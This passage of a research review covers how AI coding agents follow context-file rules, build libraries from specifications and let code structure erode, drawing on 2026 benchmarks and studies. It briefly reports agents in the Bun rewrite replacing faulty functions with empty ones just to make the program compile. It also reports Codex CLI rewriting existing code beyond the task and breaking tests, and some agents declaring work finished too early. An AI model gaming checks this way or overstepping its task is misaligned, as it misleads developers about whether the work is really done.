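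No function had the comment without the context file, compared with 67.7% of functions when the agent had a 250-line file with the rule near the top. The file changed what the agent wrote, but about a third of the functions still lacked the comment, which takes only one line to add.

Neither the file's length nor the rule's position in it had a detectable effect on compliance, which stayed between 60.0% and 67.7% for files of 25 to 500 lines and between 61.8% and 67.7% across positions. Contradicting the rule in a second file had no detectable effect either. The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it restructured an existing sidebar. The sidebar's functions lacked the comment at the start, which may have encouraged the agent to leave it out, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

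Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. Odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, so 80% compliance means odds of 4 to 1. For an agent that started there, ten more functions at the average rate would give

4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25

or about 69% compliance.

The actual decline was far less regular. In the dashboard task, compliance for functions in component files, which hold reusable parts of a page, fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. In a task that added a login system, compliance had no overall trend. In about two-thirds of the sessions, the agent omitted the comment at least once, typically first at the fourth function. It still added the comment to 55% of the functions after the first omission, so it hadn't simply lost the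 rule. McMillan found this pattern while analysing the data and wants others to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

The decline may not occur with dependency rules. Every function in a session needed the comment, and the existing code contained no examples of it. A dependency rule matters only when the agent is about to write a forbidden import, and most files in a well-ordered repository show the permitted way. But a dependency rule takes more thought to follow, so the agent could comply more often or less often than it did with the comment.

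Real commits suggest that agents often break written rules of other kinds too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., November 2026) checked commits by three agents against the context files in their repositories. On average, Copilot's commits complied with 66.0% of the applicable instructions, Claude Code's with 52.2% and Codex's with 51.2%. These figures are probably too high, because most of the checking scripts were lenient. Instructions about the development process had the lowest compliance, at 34.0%, but that gap disappeared in one of the researchers' own checks. The agents also worked in different repositories under different rules, so the ranking doesn't show that Copilot follows instructions better.

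### Rules that the code already breaks

An agent can follow a context file and still go wrong if the file is inaccurate. In a study published in November 2026, Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 path claims and 184 dependency rules in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects. A path claim names a file or folder, as each line of the shop's map does.

The maps were accurate. A program failed to find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or folders on a user's own computer. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 42% of the missing paths were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.2%. The estimate for README files, which developers write for people, was 3.5%. Bad maps are therefore unlikely to explain why overviews didn't speed up the agents in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues.

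The dependency rules were much less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out sentences that stated such rules and translated them into folders and forbidden imports, and one of the researchers reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the rules with the imports in the code. Reviewers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. That is probably an underestimate, since reviewers also found missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold.

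Agents were rarely to blame, because in 26 of the 33 cases all the forbidden imports were older than the project's first context file. One file prohibited the `encoding/json` library in business code that already imported it 107 times. Another prohibited Material UI, a library of interface components, with a note that the team was removing it. Those forbidden imports fell from 132 when the team wrote the rule to 74 at the end of the study. Rules like these describe the architecture a team is aiming for, but most of the files don't state that it is a goal.

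Existing code that breaks a written rule gives an agent a mixed signal. For example, the shop might have an old file, `shop/routes/reports.py`, that reads the database directly. An agent adding a sales report would load the rule "never import `shop.data` in `shop/routes/`" and then open this file, which breaks it. Unlike a new colleague, an agent working unattended can't ask whether the file is an exception, a mistake or evidence that the rule is out of date, so it has to decide for itself.

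### When the file and the code disagree

In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested whether agents follow the context file or the existing code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one set of conventions and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

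When the rules file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in 2 of 80. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code in 20 runs so that it agreed with the file, and 17 of those rewrites broke tests that the project already had.

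By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues had agents add an endpoint, the agents nearly always copied the code closest to it. Those agents had no written rule for the choices they faced, only an instruction to follow the existing conventions. So agents tend to copy the code when they have no specific instruction and to follow the file when it gives one. Xu and Wu attribute this to models ranking instructions above tool output. Their test covered coding conventions in small projects, and an agent might behave differently when a rule about layers makes its task harder.

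This preference for the file mostly helps a team that is moving away from an old library, because new code will probably follow the new rule, but it hurts a team whose file is out of date. Xu and Wu propose adding a sentence to the user's own instructions that tells the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report the conflict. With that sentence, 91.4% of the choices followed the code, and neither agent rewrote anything.

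In the shop, however, the sentence would backfire. It would tell the agent to copy `reports.py` and read the database from a route. A single order of precedence for all conflicts can't work when some rules are outdated and others are goals, so the team has to mark which is which. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The shop's rule might become:

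```
- Never import `shop.data` in `shop/routes/`.
  `reports.py` still does this and we are replacing it.
  Do not copy it, and do not rewrite it during other work.
```

Neither study tested notes like this one. For rules that matter, Ghimire and Damian also recommend enforcement by a tool.

### Do agents break the rules more often than people?

Ghimire and Damian also checked whether later commits broke the dependency rules. Of the 7,480 commits that changed code covered by a rule, 1,728 showed some trace of a coding agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. After human review, 5 of these agent-assisted commits (0.29%) and 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%) were found to have added a violation. One of the agent-assisted commits imported a user-interface library into a layer that was not supposed to use it.

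Agent-assisted commits had about 1.8 times the violation rate of other commits, but this comparison is based on 14 violations in total. Five were in agent-assisted commits, where the rate for other commits would predict about three. In a comparison within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits (95% interval 0.7 to 10.2, p = 0.21). The data are therefore compatible with either no difference or a large one. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would need about seven times as many commits.

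The two groups also aren't cleanly separated. Of 53 commits sampled from the group without agent traces, 3 turned out to have one, and agents that leave no trace can't be counted. The rates are per commit, so a group that makes larger changes has more chances to break a rule. These commits had already entered the projects' histories, so the data may omit violations that reviewers caught and removed beforehand.

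Most commits that touch a covered file give nobody a reason to write the forbidden import, so these two very low rates are weak evidence that agents obey dependency rules far better than they obeyed the instruction to add a comment. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects without written rules, so it can't show how many violations the rules prevented.

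## Does the structure hold over long unattended work?

The projects that Ghimire and Damian examined had human maintainers, who could reject a change that broke a rule. An agent that works alone for hours makes many changes that nobody reviews before it finishes. If the shop's developers leave an agent to build the whole order service overnight, they can test in the morning whether it works. It is harder to tell whether they could add refunds a month later without rewriting half the service, because that depends on how the agent organised the code.

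Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Over the past year, agents have become much better at completing whole programs. There is less evidence on whether those programs stay easy to change, and most of it concerns models and tools from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

### From an empty directory to a working library

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can build an installable Python library from one document, starting in an empty directory. Each of the 104 tasks comes from a real open-source library and uses that library's own tests, which the agent never sees. The researchers wrote each document from the library's code. The documents average 18,800 tokens. Each one names the required packages, shows the expected directory structure and describes the classes and functions that the tests use, and the agent decides everything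 else.

In December 2025, the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed an average of 40.2% of the tests. It passed all of them for only 3 of the 104 libraries. On libraries of 4,000 lines or more, it averaged 25.1%.

Many agents stopped too early. GPT-5, which scored 21.7%, stopped without declaring its work finished in 84.5% of the tasks. It tended to set up part of the project and then wait for a user to tell it to continue. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B declared its work finished too early, within 100 turns, in 49.0% of the tasks.

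Python could not load some of the code. An agent might leave out `__init__.py`, a file that marks a directory as a package, or write modules that fail to import each other. The tests then can't run the library's code, even if its logic is correct. Ding and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the failures to import errors but don't give a count.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, lists these results on the same benchmark:

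| Model | Average tests passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% |

A change of harness is unlikely to explain the rise, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's score differed by only one point across three harnesses. But the average doesn't show how many libraries Claude Opus 5 completed. The original libraries are public, so models may also have seen their code in training.

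Researchers have also begun to train models on this kind of task. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 4,818 tasks in which an agent writes a whole repository from its documentation. Training on them raised Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, from 5.8% to 47.2% on a similar benchmark. The November paper describes 10,159 such tasks. Training on about half of them raised another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 23.8% to 46.4% on *NL2Repo-Bench*, slightly above GPT-5.5. Both projects use tests to judge whether a repository is correct. A model can therefore learn to complete a library from these tasks, but the tests don't measure whether its code is easy to extend.

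### Passing every test

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solved only if the repository passes every hidden test, because many libraries can be unusable even when the average is 75%. Its October release has 17 tasks, nine of them in Python and the rest in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. The agent receives a requirements document and an "interface contract", which fixes the package names, functions, commands and errors that the tests use, but it chooses the architecture itself. It has two hours per task, gets no feedback from the hidden tests and must explicitly submit its work.

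The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with one run per task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 of 17 | 4 h 13 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 of 17 | 9 h 35 min | $196 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 of 17 | 5 h 18 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 10 h 14 min | $178 |
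| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 of 17 | 6 h 20 min | $59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 9 of 17 | 13 h 25 min | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 of 17 | 4 h 13 min | $3 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | OpenCode | 1 of 17 | 11 h | $7 |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged 15 minutes and less than $5 per repository. The same model solved three fewer tasks in OpenCode, but each task was run only once, so part of that difference could be chance.

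Of the 306 runs, 134 solved their task. The other 172 ended like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Submitted, passed at least 90% of the tests but not all | 95 |
| Submitted, passed fewer than 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Stopped without submitting | 19 |
| Reached a token limit, or the tests were interrupted | 4 |

The strongest combinations failed by small margins. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 505 of 507 tests for a library that reads and writes YAML, a data format, and 308 of 320 for a navigation filter in C, which no combination solved. Weaker models more often ran out of time or never submitted anything. Yang and colleagues did not trace the failed tests to their causes, so a near miss could come from a misread requirement or from a fault in how two modules work together.

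Familiarity may have helped. The researchers deliberately drew the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models had probably seen in training. The published results for each task add up to 100 successes in 198 attempts (51%) on those tasks across the 18 combinations, but only 34 in 108 (31%) on the other six. The two groups also differ in other ways, since most of the well-known projects are in Python and most of the others are not. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had almost no gap, solving 10 of the first 11 tasks and 5 of the other six.

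Neither benchmark scores the code's internal organisation. A library could keep all its logic in one file and still pass, as long as the tests can import what they need.

### A large rewrite with an engineer watching

Agents have also rewritten a much larger program than these. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how they translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. It would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

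Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which makes the model. But there is outside evidence that the new version of Bun is in use. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found that version's number and the names of 563 Rust files.

The rewrite was automated but supervised. Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with the model, tried the process on three files, and then monitored it for most of the 11 days. One instance of the model wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. When something went wrong, such as when agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones to make the program compile, Sumner changed the instructions rather than the code.

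The agents also didn't have to design Bun. Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, with the same architecture. The existing suite of about 60,000 tests is in TypeScript, so it works with either version. The Rust version passed all of the tests on every platform before Sumner merged it.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of release builds. In one case, the code inside the assertion added a file to the list that the development server reloads, so release builds stopped adding it.

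The rewrite did change which parts of the code could depend on each other. In the Zig version, any file could depend on any other. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 "crates", Rust's units of compilation, which may not depend on each other in a circle. Agents first worked out where the code in each circle belonged and then moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 instances fixed in parallel. Agents can evidently restructure a very large program to satisfy a dependency rule when the compiler rejects every violation. But the compiler had no rule about layers, so the rewrite is not evidence that agents would follow such a rule.

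Agents have also written a new product of similar size under supervision. OpenAI reports that the product reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the agents.

A port is an easier test of design than a new program, because the old version already defines the parts and what each one does. When a test suite carries over too, as Bun's did, agents can check their work against it thousands of times. The shop's developers would have neither advantage if they asked agents for a new service.

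### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier design. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a small program. At each later one, a new session receives the existing code and a description of further behaviour, but no record of the earlier conversation. The descriptions cover only what the program does when someone runs it or sends it a request, so the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests.

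In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. The tool begins with text searches in Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, then make automatic corrections, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start, it has to revise that logic twice, whereas putting each language behind a common interface would let it mostly add new code.

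The researchers tested 15 models in Python, with a prompt that asked only for a correct solution. The table shows seven of them. "All tests" is the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. "New tests" leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints, and "core tests" counts only behaviour that the description explicitly mentions or shows.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
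|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

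No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). The measure is harsh because an early mistake counts again at every later checkpoint until the agent corrects it, which is hard without seeing the tests. The core tests show that the program often did most of what the description asked for.

Performance fell as the programs grew. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share passing the core tests dropped from 64.6% to 35.5%, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Agents also did worse on the multi-step cases in *Needle in the Repo* than on the single-step ones. Neither result proves that the agents' own code was the obstacle, since later features may be harder. Separating these explanations would require giving some agents a well-designed program at the last checkpoint and comparing them with agents that continue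 from their own.

### Calculating erosion

The last two columns of the table measure the code itself. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. The calculation starts with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. It is one for a function that runs straight through, and each `if` or loop adds one. Orlanski and colleagues combine it with the function's length to get what they call its mass:

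mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the shop's program has six simple functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16. A seventh function, which calculates prices, is 36 lines long with a complexity of 16, so its mass is 16 × √36 = 96. The pricing function therefore has half the program's total mass of 192.

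Now an agent adds discount codes. It could put more branches into the price function, which might then have a complexity of 30 and 64 lines, for a mass of 30 × √64 = 240. Or it could leave that function alone and write two new ones of mass 16:

| Version | Simple functions | Price function | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discount codes | 6 × 16 = 96 | 96 | 96 / 192 = 0.50 |
| Discounts in the price function | 6 × 16 = 96 | 240 | 240 / 336 = 0.71 |
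| Discounts in two new functions | 8 × 16 = 128 | 96 | 96 / 224 = 0.43 |

All three versions can pass their tests. In the version with an erosion of 0.71, a developer who changes how discounts work has to read and edit the function that sets every price.

The measure has a sharp cutoff. Splitting the original price function into two halves with complexities of 8 and 9 would reduce erosion from 0.50 to zero, even if neither half made sense without the other. The formula also does not count imports. If a route in the shop read the database directly, erosion would stay the same, so "structural erosion" in this study does not measure how well code keeps to its layers.

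"Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### Longer functions and more copies

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the sequences, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called `forge` is an extreme example. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and used Python's standard library to read the options that a user types. By the eighth, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had gone from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which treats each of seven options separately. In simplified form:

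```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
elif arg == "--scope":
    scope = args[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif arg.startswith("--scope="):
    scope = arg[len("--scope="):]
    i += 1
# ... and so on for the other options
```

One small function that takes the option's name could handle all seven, but the agent never wrote it and copied the same lines for each new option. This kind of copying explains most of the rise in verbosity. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the checkpoints, while the share of lines matching the wasteful patterns hardly changed.

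The study doesn't show that this decay made the agents fail. Across the checkpoints, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost. Bigger programs were harder and more expensive to extend, but the agents handled tangled functions about as well as tidy ones. Tangled code might still be harder for people to read, but no developers took part in the study.

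### How much worse than human code?

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories and up to 30 commits from the history of each:

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
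| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in the 473 repositories. Among the repositories, hobby projects had similar averages to those with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub. Only 18 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

The comparison is still uneven. Each step in the agents' programs adds a complete feature, while each step in the human repositories is the gap between two sampled commits, so the growth rates are in different units. The repositories are maintained projects of many kinds, whereas the agents wrote small tools from a prompt that asked only for correctness. Nobody had human developers solve the 36 problems. Verbosity also grew in most of the human repositories, so the agents differ mainly in how much more verbose their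 code became.

Erosion also varies widely between models. GPT-5.5's erosion of 0.49 is within the ordinary range of the human repositories (standard deviation 0.22), while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.76 is well above that range.

### What quality prompts change

The agents may have written untidy code because their prompts didn't ask for anything better, so the researchers tried two prompts that did, with GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to group functions by purpose, avoid functions that do everything and leave out needless code. The "plan-first" prompt required a plan, then a simple solution, then a clean-up, and included most of the same style rules.

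| Model | Prompt | All tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

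The anti-slop prompt lowered verbosity by 27.5% to 35.6%, depending on the model, and erosion by 34.3% to 57.6%. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to a third in initial verbosity and erosion, which is about right for verbosity but understates the effect on erosion. Elsewhere, the paper gives the largest reduction in initial erosion as 62.3%.

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository (0.21 versus 0.34) and about as verbose (0.21 versus 0.19). At least for this model, then, the large gap between agents and people comes partly from a prompt that said a correct program was "all you need to do".

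The cleaner code was not more correct. GPT-5.5 passed all tests at 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and at 29 with the basic one. Across the three models, the average loss was 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Both prompts raised costs by about 12%. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, particularly as one early mistake can decide the results at several checkpoints.

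With the prompts, the code started out cleaner but then usually got worse at about the same rate as without them. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was better at the end than at the start. A team that relies on such a prompt will probably still need regular clean-ups.

### Models released since then

The newest models in *SlopCodeBench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More recent models would probably pass more checkpoints, given how much scores on *NL2Repo-Bench* have risen, but it is less certain that erosion would fall. Erosion fell with each newer OpenAI model in the main series, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.49 for GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's Opus models it rose from 0.70 for version 4.5 to 0.75 for 4.6 and 0.76 for 4.7, even though both newer versions passed the core tests more often.

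### Java projects that adopted agents

The evidence is more reassuring for projects that people maintain. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, followed 151 established open-source Java projects for 13 months each. In 74 of them, developers began using coding agents during that time, most often Claude Code. The researchers identified these projects from context files and from commits that named an agent as co-author. They matched them with 77 similar projects that showed no such signs and compared how the two groups changed over the same months.

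A tool called Arcan counted four "architectural smells" in each project every month. These are patterns of dependency that tend to make software hard to maintain:

- parts that depend on each other in a circle
- parts that depend on others less stable than themselves
- hubs, which many parts use and which themselves use many parts
- oversized packages with too many responsibilities

After adoption, the projects had 12.8% more code than predicted from the comparison group, but the number of smells had hardly changed (up 1.1%, p = 0.82). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this drop as an improvement, because it comes from the growth in code rather than the removal of smells.

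The finding of no change is not very precise, because the 95% interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Dependencies on less stable parts rose by 5.8%, which was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing four types of smell. Arcan also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, so these are underrepresented.

This result is compatible with the decay in *SlopCodeBench*, because Orlanski and colleagues measured complexity inside functions, while Arcan examines dependencies between classes and packages. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which Larsen and Moghaddam took as their starting point, found 41% more code complexity in 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but did not test, that agents may be writing more complicated code within modules while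 mostly respecting the boundaries between them.

The working conditions also differed. People were running the Java projects, which already had a structure for agents to copy. *SlopCodeBench* programs began empty, and nobody reviewed them between checkpoints. Neither study compared code with a prescribed architecture. A shop route that reads the database directly breaks the shop's rules without creating a circular dependency, a hub or an oversized package, so Arcan might not report it.

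Six months after adoption is also early to look for architectural damage. The gap in smells per thousand lines was still widening when the study ended, and Larsen and Moghaddam recommend measuring again after at least a year. They also think the effect could differ in new projects, where agents shape the structure from the start.

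## Where do models fail when they must design the system themselves?

Designing a software system means deciding what its components are, which data each one owns, how they communicate and which technologies they run on. These decisions have to meet competing goals, such as low cost, speed, reliability and ease of change. If nobody makes the decisions in advance, the agent makes them as it writes the code. For example, when Canedo withheld the architecture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built plain request handlers around a shared data store. Ghimire and Damian cite Konrad et al., who argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews.

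### Two defensible answers

Suppose the shop lets customers cancel orders, and a separate warehouse program has to stop the parcel. The shop can call that program and wait, or leave a message in a queue for it to read later:

```python
# Direct call
def cancel_order(order_id):
    warehouse.stop_parcel(order_id)      # waits for the answer
    orders.mark_cancelled(order_id)

# Event queue
def cancel_order(order_id):
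    orders.mark_cancel_requested(order_id)
    queue.publish("cancel.requested", order_id)
```

With the direct call, the customer learns at once whether the parcel was stopped, but nobody can cancel while the warehouse program is down. If the shop works 99.9% of the time and the warehouse program 99%, and they fail independently, cancelling works 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 98.9% of the time. With a queue that works 99.9% of the time, the shop can accept 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of cancellation requests. But the parcel may leave before the warehouse program reads the message, so the developers need a rule for that case. They also have to run the queue and handle messages that arrive twice.

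A shop with ten cancellations a day might reasonably choose the direct call, while a retailer with warehouses in several countries might choose the queue. A test that cancels one order while everything is running can pass with either design. An examiner who accepts only one design as correct would mark the other wrong. To grade the choice fairly, the examiner would have to know how often the warehouse program fails, what a lost parcel costs and who will maintain the queue. Researchers have therefore mostly tested models on tasks close to design but easier to grade.

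### Textbook knowledge

Models know the standard material well. Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (*SAKE*, June 2026) wrote 2,154 multiple-choice questions about software architecture and tested 11 models on them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every model answered between 89.3% and 94.2% correctly.

The models did best on quality attributes, such as availability and security, with an average of 98.2%. Their weakest category was "architectural solutions" (89.5%), where they had to pick the design choice that meets a given requirement. Quantum computing (90.3%), architectural styles (90.8%) and scalable practices (90.8%) were also below average. The models generally did better on longer questions, but in architectural solutions their average fell from about 95% on the shortest questions to 86.5% on the longest. Santilli and colleagues suggest that longer questions in this category introduce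 more plausible alternatives to tell apart.

One question from this category describes a financial system that stores every transaction as an event. Rebuilding its query database from 8 billion events takes 14 hours, but the company allows only two and must keep all history. The correct option saves regular snapshots and rebuilds separate parts in parallel. One wrong option deletes events older than 30 days, and another overwrites events in place. A model can reject both because they break the rule against losing history. A designer at work has no list of options and may not have been told the rule.

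The test allowed at most 16 tokens per answer, so the models couldn't work through the trade-offs in writing and might have done better with more room. The three researchers wrote and reviewed all the questions, and they report no scores for human architects. They describe a good score as a necessary first filter but say it doesn't guarantee good design. Results from the API tasks support this caution. A Qwen3-235B model scored 93.4% on the researchers' questions, but a model of that name passed at most 2.3% of Dente and colleagues' assertions when the prompt required layers, a database and an ORM.

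### Facts that rule options in or out

Architects also need accurate facts about particular products. Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026), in *Assistants, Not Architects*, tested this in April with Gemini 3 Pro. They asked it to describe 11 programs for running microservices (small services that call each other over a network) and five pieces of data-centre hardware. For each, the model had to list what goals the product serves, what it requires and what it can't be combined with, and give a reference for every statement. A human expert wrote a separate list, and the researchers compared the two property by property. These are the results for the 11 programs:

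| Outcome | Properties |
|---|---|
| The model and the expert agreed | 11 |
| The model's statement was wrong | 20 |
| The model was right and the expert had left it out | 14 |
| The expert listed it and the model left it out | 22 |

Of the model's 45 statements, 20 were wrong (44%, though the paper reports 43%). The model also found only 11 of the 33 correct properties from the expert's list that the researchers could classify as found or missing. For hardware, its descriptions were almost identical to the expert's. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources, because information about software is scattered over blogs and forums that may be outdated or contradict each other. When they checked the references for the wrong statements, they found poor sources or partial information.

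Errors like these matter because architects use such claims to rule out options. For example, the model generated the false claim that Docker, which runs packaged programs called containers, can't be used with Linkerd, which manages traffic between services. It had generalised from an obscure conflict between one version of each. An architect who believed the claim would discard every design that contains both.

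Another reported error is less clearly a mistake. The model wrote that an autoscaler, which adds copies of a service when traffic rises, works only with Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across machines. The researchers count this as an error because it excludes Knative, which the prompt had mentioned. But Knative runs on Kubernetes, so another expert might have accepted the statement. The error rate is a rough estimate because it relies on only one expert, whose list also lacked 14 correct properties.

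### Following the documentation instead of the goal

In a second experiment, Sahu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a whole design, which meant choosing the software on which a hotel booking system with 18 microservices would run. The first priority was ease of deployment, and the second was low latency (short response times). They used one prompt with no follow-up, and they report that Gemini's answers were not significantly different. They compared ChatGPT's design with one from their own tool, Kepler, which uses a solver to find the combination of products that satisfies rules written by experts and best fits the priorities.

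| Task | ChatGPT | Kepler |
|---|---|---|
| Run the containers | Docker | containerd |
| Distribute them across machines | Kubernetes for some services, Knative for others | Kubernetes |
| Add copies under load | Kubernetes and Knative | Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler |
| Manage traffic between services | Istio in its default mode | Linkerd |
| Let services call each other's functions | gRPC | gRPC |

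ChatGPT mostly repeated the recommendations in the application's own documentation, even where they conflicted with the stated goal. Docker still works with Kubernetes but needs extra configuration, because Kubernetes no longer supports it directly. The documentation also mentions a serverless setup, in which a platform starts services only on demand, so ChatGPT put part of the application on Knative. Nobody had asked for this, and it left the team with two systems to learn.

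The researchers then made latency the first priority. In response, ChatGPT dropped Knative and chose a faster mode of Istio. Its design now matched Kepler's except that it still used Docker, a documented default.

A measurement on ten machines confirmed part of this. Istio's default mode was slower than both Linkerd and Istio's faster mode. The experiment didn't measure how much trouble Docker or Knative would have caused, and no team deployed the two designs to find out which was easier. Kepler also had an advantage because its rules came from experts who had already worked out which properties matter. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that further prompting can improve a model's design, but point out that the architect must first recognise the bad suggestions.

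### Recovering a design from code

A model that can't identify the architecture in existing code is unlikely to extend it well. In *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) tested whether models can draw a project's architecture from its source code. They generated 4,137 diagrams for 340 open-source repositories and compared them with the diagrams that the projects' developers had published. The study appeared in March 2026, but the models it tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5) were all from 2024.

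The models' usual mistake was to make their diagrams too detailed. They tended to draw individual pieces of code instead of the main parts of the system. A useful diagram of the shop might have one box each for routes, services, data access and the database, while a diagram like the models' would have separate boxes for `get_order`, `find_order` and `Order`.

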